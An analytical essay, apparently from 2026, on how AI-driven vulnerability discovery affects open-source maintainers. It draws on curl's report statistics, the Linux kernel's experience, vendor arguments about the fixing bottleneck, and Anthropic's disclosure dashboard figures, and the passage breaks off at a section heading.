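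Before language models, different searchers seldom found the same flaw. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) studied more than 2,600 vulnerabilities and found that more than one party had discovered 12.7% of them. The share ranged from 10.8% in the Chrome browser to 21.9% in Android. Lillian Ablon of the research institute RAND examined 207 zero-days held by a private group and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed 5.7% of them per year. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), a slide presentation, offered two explanations for such low rates. Flaws may be plentiful, in which case fixing one protects people only modestly, or they may be hard to find.

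AI seems to have made it considerably more common for different teams to find the same flaw. The same slides list 2 duplicates among 85 OpenSSL flaws from 2014 to 2016. In April 2026 OpenSSL fixed seven flaws, and according to Fort, at least three of them had been reported by more than one team. AISLE reported one of those on 6 January. Anthropic reported it 63 days later, while it was still unpatched, and an attacker could have found it in that time too.

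The Linux kernel's maintainers have seen the same thing on a larger scale. Greg Kroah-Hartman wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. PC Gamer reported that he told people who find a bug with AI to assume somebody else probably has too.

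Duplicate reports are a nuisance for maintainers but a fairly good sign for defence, because a fix is more likely to remove a vulnerability an attacker knows about. The evidence has a large gap, though, because it covers only people who report what they find. Attackers don't, and they can search where others aren't looking. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* notes that they already do this when fuzzing, by focusing on code that public fuzzers don't cover. They could also use a different model from the defender's, since *HoF-Bench* found that the vulnerabilities different models miss overlap only partly.

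It is also unclear how close defenders are to finding nearly all the flaws. *Vulnerabilities and exploits* guesses that Mythos Preview, together with earlier methods, found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. That would be well past the turning point for those who update promptly, and around it for an organisation that installs half its fixes in time. Shoshitaishvili's count makes the guess look optimistic for the Linux kernel, unless most of his additional flaws are minor. Fort also reported in September that AISLE had found six flaws in curl after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. AISLE has an interest in that comparison, but curl's maintainers patched all six. Some heavily searched projects probably have few serious flaws left. There is no good estimate of how many remain in most software, and developers keep adding new code.

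### What each side can do with a flaw

Defenders have a large advantage because they can change the code. A maintainer who accepts a fix removes the flaw from every later copy of the program. Once downstream users install the fixed version, an exploit that took months to develop stops working on their systems, even if its owner had kept it secret for years. Attackers have no equivalent, because finding a flaw doesn't stop a rival or a maintainer from finding it too.

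Defenders can also search code for vulnerabilities before its release. AISLE reported six further problems in OpenSSL that the maintainers fixed before the faulty code reached a release. This avoids the patch gap completely, because no user has to update and attackers have no vulnerable installation to target. Companies that keep their source code private have a further advantage that open-source projects lack, since attackers have to work without the code.

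Attackers have less to do than defenders. They may need only one usable flaw to break into a system, while its defenders have to worry about all of them. Attackers also don't have to persuade a maintainer to accept a fix, test it against other products or wait for a release. They can tolerate unreliable tools because they can usually try another exploit if one fails, whereas a bad patch can take a hospital's systems offline. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools because there are no standard methods for assuring the tools' quality, a constraint attackers don't face.

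An attacker needs only one flaw, so the last few left unfixed are especially important. Fixing two of four flaws may not help a victim who is exposed to the other two. The number of flaws still matters across many victims, because they run different software and attackers sometimes have to combine several flaws.

Easier discovery may nevertheless help defenders more. An attacker could always spend months looking for a single flaw in one place, but few defenders had the resources to search all their code that carefully. LWN (2026), a news site for Linux developers, quotes a statement from a team that had used Mythos Preview and believed that closing this gap "erodes the attacker's long-term advantage by making all discoveries cheap". Attackers also had more flaws than they could use before these models arrived, according to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*. If so, extra discoveries are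 worth less to them, and help with writing exploits is worth more.

That reasoning works best where defenders know the software at least as well as attackers do. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie suggest that models are weakest on software unlike their training data, such as medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking systems. An attacker who knows one of those fields could supply the missing expertise and get much better results from the same model than AI companies and their chosen partners, who might have nobody with that knowledge.

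Sild's prediction is most likely to hold for attacks that don't depend on undiscovered flaws in code. Baer told VentureBeat that most intrusions come from misconfigurations, and Dohr notes that a source-code scanner can't detect how a customer has set up a live system. A company that fixes every flaw in its software can still have its data stolen if someone leaves a database open to the internet.

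## The case that fixing flaws, not finding them, is the limit

The number of flaws an attacker can use depends partly on how fast maintainers write fixes and users install them. Several people who reacted to the February launch thought this speed mattered more than discovery. They argued that companies and open-source projects already knew of more flaws than they could deal with, so better discovery would mostly add to the backlog.

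### A faster machine in front of a slow one

Mitch Ashley, an analyst at the research and advisory firm Futurum, took the argument from Eliyahu Goldratt, who wrote about factory management. According to Goldratt's *theory of constraints*, the slowest step in a process sets the pace of the whole. If a furniture factory can cut parts for 100 chairs a day but paint only 40, a faster cutting machine will add to the parts waiting for paint without increasing the number of finished chairs.

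Ashley says programmers learned that automating one step of their work moves the delay to the next. Once they had automated building software, testing held them up, and once they had automated testing, approvals before deployment did. He thinks security vendors ignored this lesson. For a decade they sold "shift-left" tools, which look for flaws earlier in development, and he says these disappointed because "discovery was never the constraint". The slow steps were triage, checking patches, testing and deployment, and he says AI discovery "builds a larger queue" in front of them. He wants vendors to automate those steps instead.

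"Never" is too strong, and Ashley gives no data for it. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD went unfixed because nobody had found it.

Manoj Nair, chief innovation officer at Snyk, wrote three days after the launch that "discovery alone does not reduce enterprise risk". He thinks the hard part is checking AI-written fixes and applying them safely at scale. A language model may give different results for the same code from one run to the next, so Nair wants a further check by *deterministic* tools, which apply fixed rules and always give the same result.

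In Snyk's *Anthropic Just Launched Claude Code Security*, his colleague Randall Degges described how a company handles a finding, a process that better scanning does not shorten. The security team ranks the finding and opens a ticket for a developer, who looks at it three sprints later (a sprint is a fixed period of planned work, often two weeks). The developer has to understand the flaw and its context, then attempts a fix and perhaps introduces a new problem, and the security team scans again.

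SRLabs, a security consultancy, sees verification as the main bottleneck. An expert has to decide whether an attacker can reach the flawed code and what damage would follow. *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* says that AI gives the firm's auditors useful leads, but almost all of those leads still need expert review. The auditors therefore review code by hand first and use AI late, to catch what they missed. SRLabs advises companies not to act on a finding until it comes with a way to reproduce the flaw, a failing test, or an argument that traces how an outsider's input reaches the sensitive code.

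Most of these speakers sell products or services for the steps they call the bottleneck. Snyk's scanner competes directly with Anthropic's tool, and Globes' *Claude Code reshuffles the cybersecurity deck* lists Snyk among the companies that the launch might hurt. Snyk also sells fixing tools that run inside Claude Code, so its products partly complement Anthropic's. SRLabs sells code audits. Futurum advises technology companies, including some that Ashley discusses, though he says he owns no shares in them. Cycode sells a platform that ranks and manages scanners' findings, and its chief executive, Lior Levy, told Globes that such platforms become more valuable as scanners improve.

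Anthropic sells the tool that finds flaws, so it has reason to emphasize discovery, but by June it too was saying that the bottleneck came after discovery. In October, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts were still saying the same.

### Five fixes a month

Suppose a project's maintainers can fix five flaws a month and have no backlog. While they receive two reports a month, they fix everything. Then people start using AI tools on the code, and reports rise to 20 a month. The backlog grows by 15 a month and reaches 90 after six months. The table adds some variations, all with made-up numbers.

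| Reports per month | Fixes the maintainers can make per month | Fixed after six months | Waiting after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 24 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 30 | 90 |
| 40 | 5 | 30 | 210 |
| 20 | 10 | 60 | 60 |

Once reports have reached 20 a month, doubling discovery again produces no extra fixes and more than doubles the backlog. Doubling the capacity to fix produces 30 more fixes and shortens the wait. If the maintainers work through reports in order, a report that arrives at the end of the six months waits 18 months at the original capacity and six months at double capacity. The backlog still grows at double capacity, and the maintainers would need four times their original capacity to stop that growth.

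The top three rows show the opposite. With two reports a month, extra capacity to fix flaws adds no fixes, while doubling discovery doubles them. Ashley's argument therefore applies to projects and companies that are already fixing as many flaws as they can. A small library that nobody has examined closely may be far below that limit.

The table also treats all flaws as equally serious. Suppose one flaw in five is severe. With two reports a month, the maintainers fix two or three severe flaws in six months. With 20 a month, they could fix all 24 severe flaws and six others, provided they could tell which ones were severe. A project with a backlog it can't clear can be much safer than it was when it had no backlog.

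That depends on quick triage, and for Stenberg at curl, triage is the slow part. Suppose a volunteer has 40 hours a month and spends six hours checking each report and two hours fixing the flaw. That allows five fixes a month. If 20 new reports arrive each month, checking them all to find the severe ones would take 120 hours, or three months, and by then another 60 would have arrived. This is why SRLabs wants evidence with each finding. If a good test case cut the checking to two hours, the same volunteer could fix ten flaws a month.

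### Fifteen minutes per flaw

Idan Plotnik, co-founder and chief executive of the security company Apiiro, estimates that 20 new vulnerabilities per developer per sprint, at 15 minutes each, require five hours of review, according to Pixee's *Claude Code Security Spooked Wall Street. The npm Worm Should Have* (2026). At the same rate, a mid-sized company's backlog of 2,000 to 5,000 business-critical vulnerabilities would take another 500 to 1,250 hours.

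Plotnik's figures are too small to support his conclusion unless they leave out most of the work of fixing a flaw. Five hours is about 6% of a two-week sprint. The backlog estimate uses the same 15 minutes per flaw, and at a company with 100 developers even the larger total comes to 12.5 hours each, less than two working days. If that were all the work, most companies could clear their backlogs in a month. They don't, so most of the time must go to things 15 minutes can't cover, such as understanding the code, writing the fix and testing that nothing else breaks. At four hours per flaw, even the smaller backlog would take 8,000 hours.

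He has a commercial interest in that conclusion. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Apiiro was already selling an automated fixing product, AutoFix Agent, in August 2025, and Ynetnews' *New Apiiro AI SAST uses deep code analysis* describes an Apiiro code scanner that competes with Anthropic's. Pixee, also a vendor, says companies take 252 days on average to fix a flaw and concludes that finding more of them faster "makes the problem worse".

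### What outsiders could see in February

Guy Azari, a former security researcher at Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, gave the most quoted figure. He told the technology news site The Register that only two or three of the 500 flaws Anthropic found had been fixed and that none had a CVE record. Slashdot's *AI Can Find Hundreds of Software Bugs* (2026) summarised the interview on 26 February, three weeks after Anthropic published its research.

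Azari's number matches what outsiders could verify at the time. Anthropic had described only three flaws in detail, and on launch day Malcolm had found three committed fixes and no CVE records. Nobody outside Anthropic and the affected projects could check the other flaws, because coordinated disclosure keeps such reports private. Outsiders would have seen nothing whether Anthropic had not yet reported a flaw or the maintainers were working on it, had rejected it as harmless, or had fixed it without saying who found it.

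"Two to three" was therefore the number of publicly visible fixes, and the true number may have been higher. According to Sawers, Anthropic said at the launch that it was still working through triage and disclosure with maintainers, so a low count in February was likely however fast the maintainers worked. Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing a total. SRLabs was more careful with the same evidence, treating Malcolm's check of the three flaws as a reason to ask whether the rest followed the same pattern.

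Later evidence suggests that Azari was right to worry. In November, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cited a VulnCheck researcher's count of 217 fixes among thousands of flaws reported through Project Glasswing.

The Slashdot summary also describes a backlog at the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity scores to CVE records. Many organisations use these details to decide what to patch first. In 2025 roughly 30,000 records were waiting for analysis, and nearly two-thirds of reported open-source vulnerabilities had no severity score from the database. The backlog doesn't slow maintainers, who can fix a flaw without a score, but it does affect a hospital or bank that has to choose among hundreds of updates. It also predates Anthropic's tool, which suggests the system was already struggling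 before AI discovery took off. Another 500 records would add less than 2% to the backlog.

### Flaws that nobody has found

The comparison with a factory fails in one important way, because undiscovered flaws, unlike uncut wood, are already on users' computers and can harm them. When a project's list of known flaws grows from zero to 90, its software has not become less safe, because those 90 flaws were there before.

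This is the obvious answer to Ashley, and it is close to what Anthropic says in its launch announcement about finding weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Joshua Woodruff, chief executive of MassiveScale.AI, was more specific about the danger in CSO Online's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Security rollout is an industry wakeup call* (2026). He said an attacker with a similar model could find the same 500 flaws "right now" and would exploit them without reporting them, but he gave no example of an attacker who had done so.

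Knowing about a flaw is also useful before there is a patch. A company that finds one in its own web service can switch off the affected feature, limit who can reach it or watch for attacks. Users of an open-source project usually can't, because the report stays private and they don't know about the flaw.

But a known flaw stays open until someone fixes it. In the queue example, users would wait 18 months for a fix to the last flaw reported, and a finder who published it after the customary 90 days would expose them long before then. Unfound flaws are a good reason to keep looking, but their existence doesn't settle whether a vendor should spend its next million dollars on finding or fixing, which was Ashley's subject. He is probably right that a project at its limit should spend it on fixing.

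### Patches from the same model

Ashley's charge that vendors were automating the wrong part of the work is a little unfair to Anthropic, whose tool also drafts fixes. At launch, users could ask Claude to fix a finding, and it would prepare a code change, labelled with the type of flaw and the file, for the team to review and merge as usual. According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, the current version drafts a patch for every validated finding and puts it on a separate branch, a copy of the code where developers can review it. Degges credited the company for this and called using AI to fix flaws the real breakthrough.

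The idea had some independent support. Justin Cappos, a New York University professor, helped design the format of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*, he says AI tools did better than expected at both finding and patching complex vulnerabilities, though he thinks the technology is still at an early stage.

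A drafted patch still needs a reviewer. Woodruff objected that the same model would be "both auditor and repair crew", and that if developers approve its patches without reading them, "the fix becomes the new attack surface". Ravid Circus of Seemplicity, another security vendor, called this a single point of failure. The risk seems real but varies with the flaw. Developers can test a patch for a crash by rerunning the program. A patch for a logic error is harder to judge, and a model that misunderstood the program's purpose when looking for the flaw may well repeat the mistake in the fix.

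Degges goes further and says an AI-written fix has "a coin-flip chance of introducing a new vulnerability", but his evidence doesn't support that. He cites a 62% "insecurity rate" from BaxBench, a test in which models write server software, but that figure includes programs that didn't work. He also reports that the best model in the test, Claude Opus 4.5, produced code that was both correct and secure 56% of the time. More importantly, writing a new program is a different task from repairing a known flaw in an existing one, and Degges says language models are "great at" producing a fix when they start from a well-understood finding. His advice to scan every patch again with a deterministic tool before merging it is still sensible.

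Drafted patches also save time on what may be the quicker part of the job. The volunteer with 40 hours a month spent six hours checking each report and two hours fixing the flaw, enough to finish five a month. A ready-made patch that takes one hour to review raises that to between five and six, while the good test case raised it to ten. Drafted patches will save more time in a company where developers understand a flaw quickly but need days to repair it.

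After a fix is merged, somebody still has to publish a release and users have to install it. A company that runs its own web service can do both in an afternoon, so Anthropic's tool may shorten the whole process for that company. It can't do the same for a library used inside thousands of other products.

Money and staff make a large difference to how many flaws a project can fix. LWN's *Firefox* notes that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, so a project with paid engineers and its own update system can work through a very long list. But ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) reports that even Microsoft was struggling to keep up with fixing the flaws that Project Glasswing was finding in its code. In mid-May, dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers met to discuss them.

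## The maintainers' case: reports cost volunteers time

Microsoft pays the engineers who deal with its reports, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers. They complain that AI has made reports easy to send, while a person still has to spend hours answering each one, whether or not it is correct.

### What a report asks of a maintainer

curl is a useful example because its lead developer has described every step. As Stenberg explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), reports arrive privately, and one of the seven people on the security team usually replies within an hour. Several of them then check the claim. They read the code, run any test program the reporter has sent and ask follow-up questions. Most reports turn out not to describe a security problem, and the work ends there.

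If the flaw is real, the team and the reporter work out what an attacker could do with it and rate it low, medium, high or critical. They write and test a fix, then write an advisory, a public notice that explains the flaw, lists the affected versions and identifies the exact change that introduced it. The team also reserves a CVE identifier, warns the makers of open-source operating systems about a week before the release, and publishes the advisory on release day.

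Maintainers are therefore done with a false report once they have checked it, but a correct one requires further work. Deciding whether a report describes a vulnerability is hard even for people who do it every day. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, describes confirming a seventh vulnerability for the next release one Friday afternoon, then changing his mind and calling it "just a bug".

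### The OpenSC exchange

On the day Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, two people discussed the company's February findings on oss-security, a public mailing list. Joe Malcolm had found no CVE records for the three published flaws and only one released fix. He didn't know why, but suggested that the maintainers might disagree with Anthropic about how much the flaws mattered. He also wondered whether the other 498 or so flaws lacked records.

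Eli Schwartz replied that afternoon, but only about OpenSC. He quoted the developer's complaint about strcat, the notorious function behind that flaw. The developer had proposed replacing it with strlcat, which checks that the result fits, but put "safe" in quotation marks. Schwartz thought the project had made the change "solely because they were fed up" with what he called "security report harassment". In his view, the developers considered the change pointless and hoped it would stop language models from reporting strcat again.

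The note supports part of Schwartz's claim. It gives the reports as the reason for the change, and the quotation marks suggest that the developer was not very impressed by the replacement. But it mentions static analysis tools, not language models, and doesn't discuss whether the overflow Anthropic described could happen. Schwartz added "solely" and the idea that the change was pointless. Nobody from OpenSC joined the exchange, so it doesn't show whether the maintainers disputed the flaw, or accepted it and were also tired of reports about strcat.

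SRLabs nevertheless cites the exchange as evidence that reporting pressure "already changes maintainer behavior". That is probably true, but curl's history is much better evidence.

OpenSC's maintainers did act on later findings from Anthropic. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* (2026) records a different overflow, which the security firm Trail of Bits reported to them on 3 March. A patch was out by 29 March, although the report didn't include a test program to trigger the flaw. The model, Trail of Bits and the maintainers all rated its severity low. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-40510* (2026) gives another OpenSC flaw, found by Nicholas Carlini, a severity score of 1 out of 10. An attacker would have to be physically present with a specially made smart card or USB device to exploit it. Both reports were correct and both flaws needed fixing, but neither is likely to have put many people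 at risk.

### Hundreds of reports at once

In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, and a less popular one a single report a month. Within weeks of Anthropic's launch, some projects were getting hundreds at once. If a report takes two to eight hours, 100 reports take 200 to 800 hours, or five to twenty weeks of full-time work. Even at the old rate of two or three reports a week, a volunteer could spend up to 24 hours a week on them.

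Part of the increase came from OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets almost anyone set up an AI agent to search projects for bugs and submit reports automatically. Robinson said many of the people behind these reports couldn't answer the maintainers' questions about them. That slows checking, because the maintainers have to work out alone what the report means.

At that point most of the false reports were going to the best-known projects, which have the most people to deal with them. James Ranson, who maintains the Trickster project, told Axios that smaller projects were "all just praying that we don't become the next target". A project that normally gets one report a month would take more than eight years to receive 100.

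### False reports and the end of curl's bounty

curl started paying for valid reports in April 2019. Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, explained why it stopped on 31 January 2026. The programme had paid more than $100,000 and produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had described a real one, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 hours in total, roughly in line with Robinson's range. When 15% of reports are valid, the team has to check about seven to find one vulnerability, which takes 10 to 80 hours. At 5% it has to check 20, which takes 30 to 240 hours. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he said his colleagues might have only three hours a week for it, so a single false report could use up all the time one of them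 has for curl that week.

Long, well-written false reports can take hours each to disprove, and language models are very good at producing them. The team can dismiss an obviously bad report in a few minutes, so 100 of those would take far less than Robinson's 200 hours.

Besides AI, Stenberg blamed careless people and reporters who exaggerated their findings, and he suspected that the money encouraged them. The decline began in late 2024, long before Claude Code Security existed. curl was also unusual among open-source projects that paid bounties. HackerOne, the platform that handled its reports, found that volumes at Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed flat or fallen slightly. After January, curl still accepted reports but no longer paid for them.

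Even then, some critics of AI reports also saw value in the tools. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) covers a conference talk in early February in which Stenberg complained about false reports but said that language models sometimes found flaws other tools had missed. NYU Tandon quotes Justin Cappos, who had praised AI tools' results on complex vulnerabilities, as saying that many AI-generated bug reports amounted to "a lot of junk". The results depend heavily on who uses the tool and how carefully they check its output. Anthropic, for instance, had people validate its February findings before reporting them.

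In *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my*, Josh Bressers also blamed the users. He expected a glut of false reports, and then for projects to ban the people sending them. He thought few of those people would learn to do better, because a proper security report takes more work than they would be willing to do.

False reports became much less of a problem for curl within about two months, but bans probably weren't the main reason. Stenberg had complained in 2025 that a banned user could open a new account. Report quality also improved at many projects at about the same time, which suggests that the models, or the way people used them, had improved.

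### From false reports to true ones

In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote on 22 April that false AI reports were "not a problem anymore". The curl project was receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, almost all written with some help from AI, and 15–16% described a real vulnerability. He asked other maintainers on social media whether they saw the same, and people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python, Django and Wireshark, said they did. The poll was informal, and maintainers with nothing to complain about had less reason to answer.

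The Linux kernel's maintainers gave a similar account. Greg Kroah-Hartman said that false reports had been "kind of funny" until "the world switched" about a month earlier and good ones started to arrive (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willy Tarreau said that the kernel's security list had received two or three reports a week two years earlier, rising to about 10 a week over the following year and then to between five and ten a day in 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). He attributed the first increase entirely to AI slop, but said that most of the 2026 reports were correct and that the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them.

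curl's figures suggest that better reports don't end the maintainers' complaint. The table draws on several of Stenberg's posts, including *curl on OSS-Scanner* for the share of ordinary bugs in 2026. The last figure in that row is the remainder.

| Period | Reports | Real vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | About 6 a month | 15% | 19% | 65% |
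| 2025 | 2 to 4 a week | Under 5% | – | – |
| 2026 | More than 1 a day by May | 15–16% | About 43% | About 40% |

In the first period, curl received two or three reports a month that required a fix, counting both vulnerabilities and ordinary bugs. At the rate of May 2026, it would receive about 18 a month. Total reports grew about fivefold, while those that required a fix grew about sevenfold. The share of reports that were real vulnerabilities had returned to its level before AI, so that share alone would not show the increase in work.

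In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) described his workload in late May. He already worked about 50 hours a week and was now spending almost all his days on security reports. His wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours, and he was concerned about his teammates too. The team could in principle ignore the reports, but they felt responsible for software used on billions of devices. Stenberg also asked companies that use curl to buy support contracts, which help pay for his job. This gives him a financial reason to draw attention to the load, but other projects' accounts make the growth in reports easy to believe.

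Bressers predicted this in February, writing that even if every report were correct, a sudden influx would create "A LOT" of work, because security fixes are harder than ordinary ones and cause more anguish. He expected careful researchers, such as Joshua Rogers, whom he had interviewed about AI bug-finding, to make it bearable by helping with patches and being patient with overworked projects. Some researchers did, but maintainers who receive a good patch still have to test it, rate the flaw and write the advisory.

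### Correct reports about minor flaws

Many of the new reports described the code correctly but misjudged how much the findings mattered. In May, someone with access to Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl for the project, and the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, the security team needed several hours to narrow them down to one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others were documented behaviour, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. The report was still useful to curl because it also clearly described about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

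A much larger batch arrived on 5 November, after curl had signed up for Anthropic's OSS Scanner. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 44 of which Anthropic's analysis had rated low severity. The maintainers worked on them for days and accepted five as vulnerabilities, all low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not problems. The suggested patch for the remaining one would have created the vulnerability the report described.

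Forty-one of the 45 reports identified something to fix, an excellent result by the standards of 2025. Only 11% described real vulnerabilities, but that share looks worse than it should because curl had recently adopted a stricter definition. Stenberg noted, however, that AI tends to find bugs no user has run into. Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved when he described the batch, and he said curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

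That stricter standard was a response to the load. Since 26 October, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in its public issue tracker. Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that anyone can help judge them there. He did not expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hoped more people would share it.

Ignoring low-severity flaws would not work. If curl refuses a CVE record for a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and another body can issue one. Even when a refusal is upheld, defending it takes time. One reporter appealed over a bug that required a web address with a misplaced dot, which the normal system for looking up addresses doesn't allow. MITRE, which rules on such disputes, asked curl for its reasons in February, May and June, got much the same answer each time, and then agreed with curl.

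Issuing the record also creates work for others. curl has around 30 billion installations, and Stenberg points out that each new record prompts checks and updates by security teams all over the world, even for flaws that will probably never hurt anyone. Bressers made no separate forecast for minor flaws, but he thought downstream organisations would be unable to keep up with hundreds of open-source security updates a week, even with unlimited use of AI.

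### Serious flaws in a long queue

Serious flaws have been rare in curl. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced the first flaw that the team had rated high severity since October 2023. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September with a complete test environment, which Stenberg later called "awesome". A malicious server could in principle use the flaw to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file, though curl's team thought a crash was much more likely. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities.

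So curl could handle one serious report quickly, even with a long list of others. Its record doesn't show that serious reports alone are more than volunteers can handle. The greater danger for a project like curl is that a serious report arrives among dozens of minor ones and nobody gets to it in time, because maintainers can't tell which kind a report is until they read it. Anthropic's report was clear enough to avoid this delay, but a vague one could easily have waited much longer.

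curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports from 1 July to 3 August 2026 because of the load, except from customers with support contracts. When the pause ended, Stenberg wrote that the maintainers had felt relieved within days and gone back to reviewing features and improving documentation. He knew of no harm to users but admitted that it was too early to be sure. If Tong had found the serious flaw in early July, the report would have waited about a month. Several other projects took a break too.

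Some maintainers expect the load to ease. A HAProxy developer who commented on *High-Quality Chaos* thought projects were clearing a backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old, and would later receive fewer reports than before. Stenberg gave this view some support in May, when he noticed that new flaws in curl were slowly becoming harder to find. But in October he wrote that he could see "no end" to the reports and did not expect them to decrease in the next several months. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as its bounty programme had produced in almost seven years.

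## Whether the findings become fixes

curl may not be typical, and few maintainers document their work as thoroughly as Stenberg does. Broader evidence comes from Anthropic, which since 22 May has published running totals for the flaws its researchers find in open-source code with Claude. Anthropic (2026) last updated this dashboard on 2 November, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) was still quoting the same totals on 30 November. At the last update, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%.

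### The stages of the count

Each finding starts as a *candidate*, a crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has found and nobody has checked. Anthropic sends some to one of six outside security firms, which tries to reproduce the problem, rates its severity and writes a report if it is real. It sends others straight to the maintainers, sometimes because they have asked for every candidate.

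Anthropic calls a finding "disclosed" once it has reported it to the maintainers, whether or not it is public (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, oss-security mailing list). The finding becomes "acknowledged" when the maintainers reply and "patched" when they fix it, which can happen in either order. For example, Anthropic reported an overflow in OpenSC in March, and it dates the patch to 29 March and the maintainers' reply to 9 May.

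What counts as patched isn't entirely clear. The dashboard says maintainers have "created and released" a fix, but the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) requires only that a patch "has landed" after the report. A fix can land on a project's main branch well before any release contains it, as happened with Ghostscript.

The table compares three updates. Most of the August figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. The August total for reports is the sum of two categories he lists.

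| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | – | 680 |
| Acknowledged | 1,451 | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Acknowledged, as a share of reported | 91% | – | 71% |
| Patched, as a share of reported | 6% | 18% | 12% |

The patched share doubled between May and November, but it had been higher in August. Anthropic made about 220 reports a month until late August and more than 1,200 a month after that, while the new patches it counted fell from about 100 a month to about 90. This is consistent with Mitch Ashley's bottleneck argument. The number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

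Anthropic also has a backlog of candidate vulnerabilities that it has not yet reported. Between May and November, Claude produced about 90 candidates a day and the company reported about 21. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send out all its candidates at its pace up to then. The backlog has since grown by half, to nearly 33,000, though many of those candidates will turn out to be false or duplicates.

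Some of the delay in fixing flaws occurs before maintainers hear about them. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the others were already known, or were flaws the maintainers were unlikely to fix. But Anthropic also says it is holding back many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them. In May, it counted 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity that it had not yet reported.

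### Why 12% is not a success rate

Patches take time, so a sudden increase in reports lowers the share of flaws that have been patched, even if maintainers work as fast as before. Suppose they fix every flaw exactly three months after they hear of it. If they receive 100 reports a month, they will have fixed 300 of 600 flaws after six months, or 50%. If they receive 1,000 reports in the sixth month instead of 100, they will have fixed 300 of 1,500, or 20%.

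Something like this probably happened in the autumn. More than half of the reports in the November total were less than ten weeks old.

The older reports are more informative because, by November, maintainers had had more than five months to fix the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for these flaws, only 39% of them would have been patched. The real share must be lower, because some patches were for later reports. However, some of the 1,596 are probably duplicates, which don't need their own patches.

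The patch count may also be too low. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing advisories, so Anthropic depends on Claude to find those patches in the projects' code. Anthropic also says the count doesn't guarantee that users have installed the patches.

The fall in acknowledgements is harder to interpret. Recent reports again explain part of it, since some maintainers will reply later. The share of reports that are unreviewed fell from 71% in May to 63% in November, so it doesn't explain the decline. Anthropic's glossary mentions that maintainers now receive more reports from all sources. An acknowledgement is also weak evidence of progress, because a reply rejecting the report counts as one.

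Anthropic also found that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings, and in November it stopped counting the duplicates. The November list has 1,654 of them. If Anthropic had already reported them all and still counted them, the patched share would be about 9% instead of 12%.

Most of these duplicates probably reached maintainers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the company said in early October that it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted them in bulk. The November total of 3,225 direct reports plus the 1,654 duplicates is 4,879, which is close to the October figure. If this is not a coincidence, about a third of the unverified reports repeated something else Anthropic had found, and maintainers had to work that out themselves.

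### VulnCheck's count of 217

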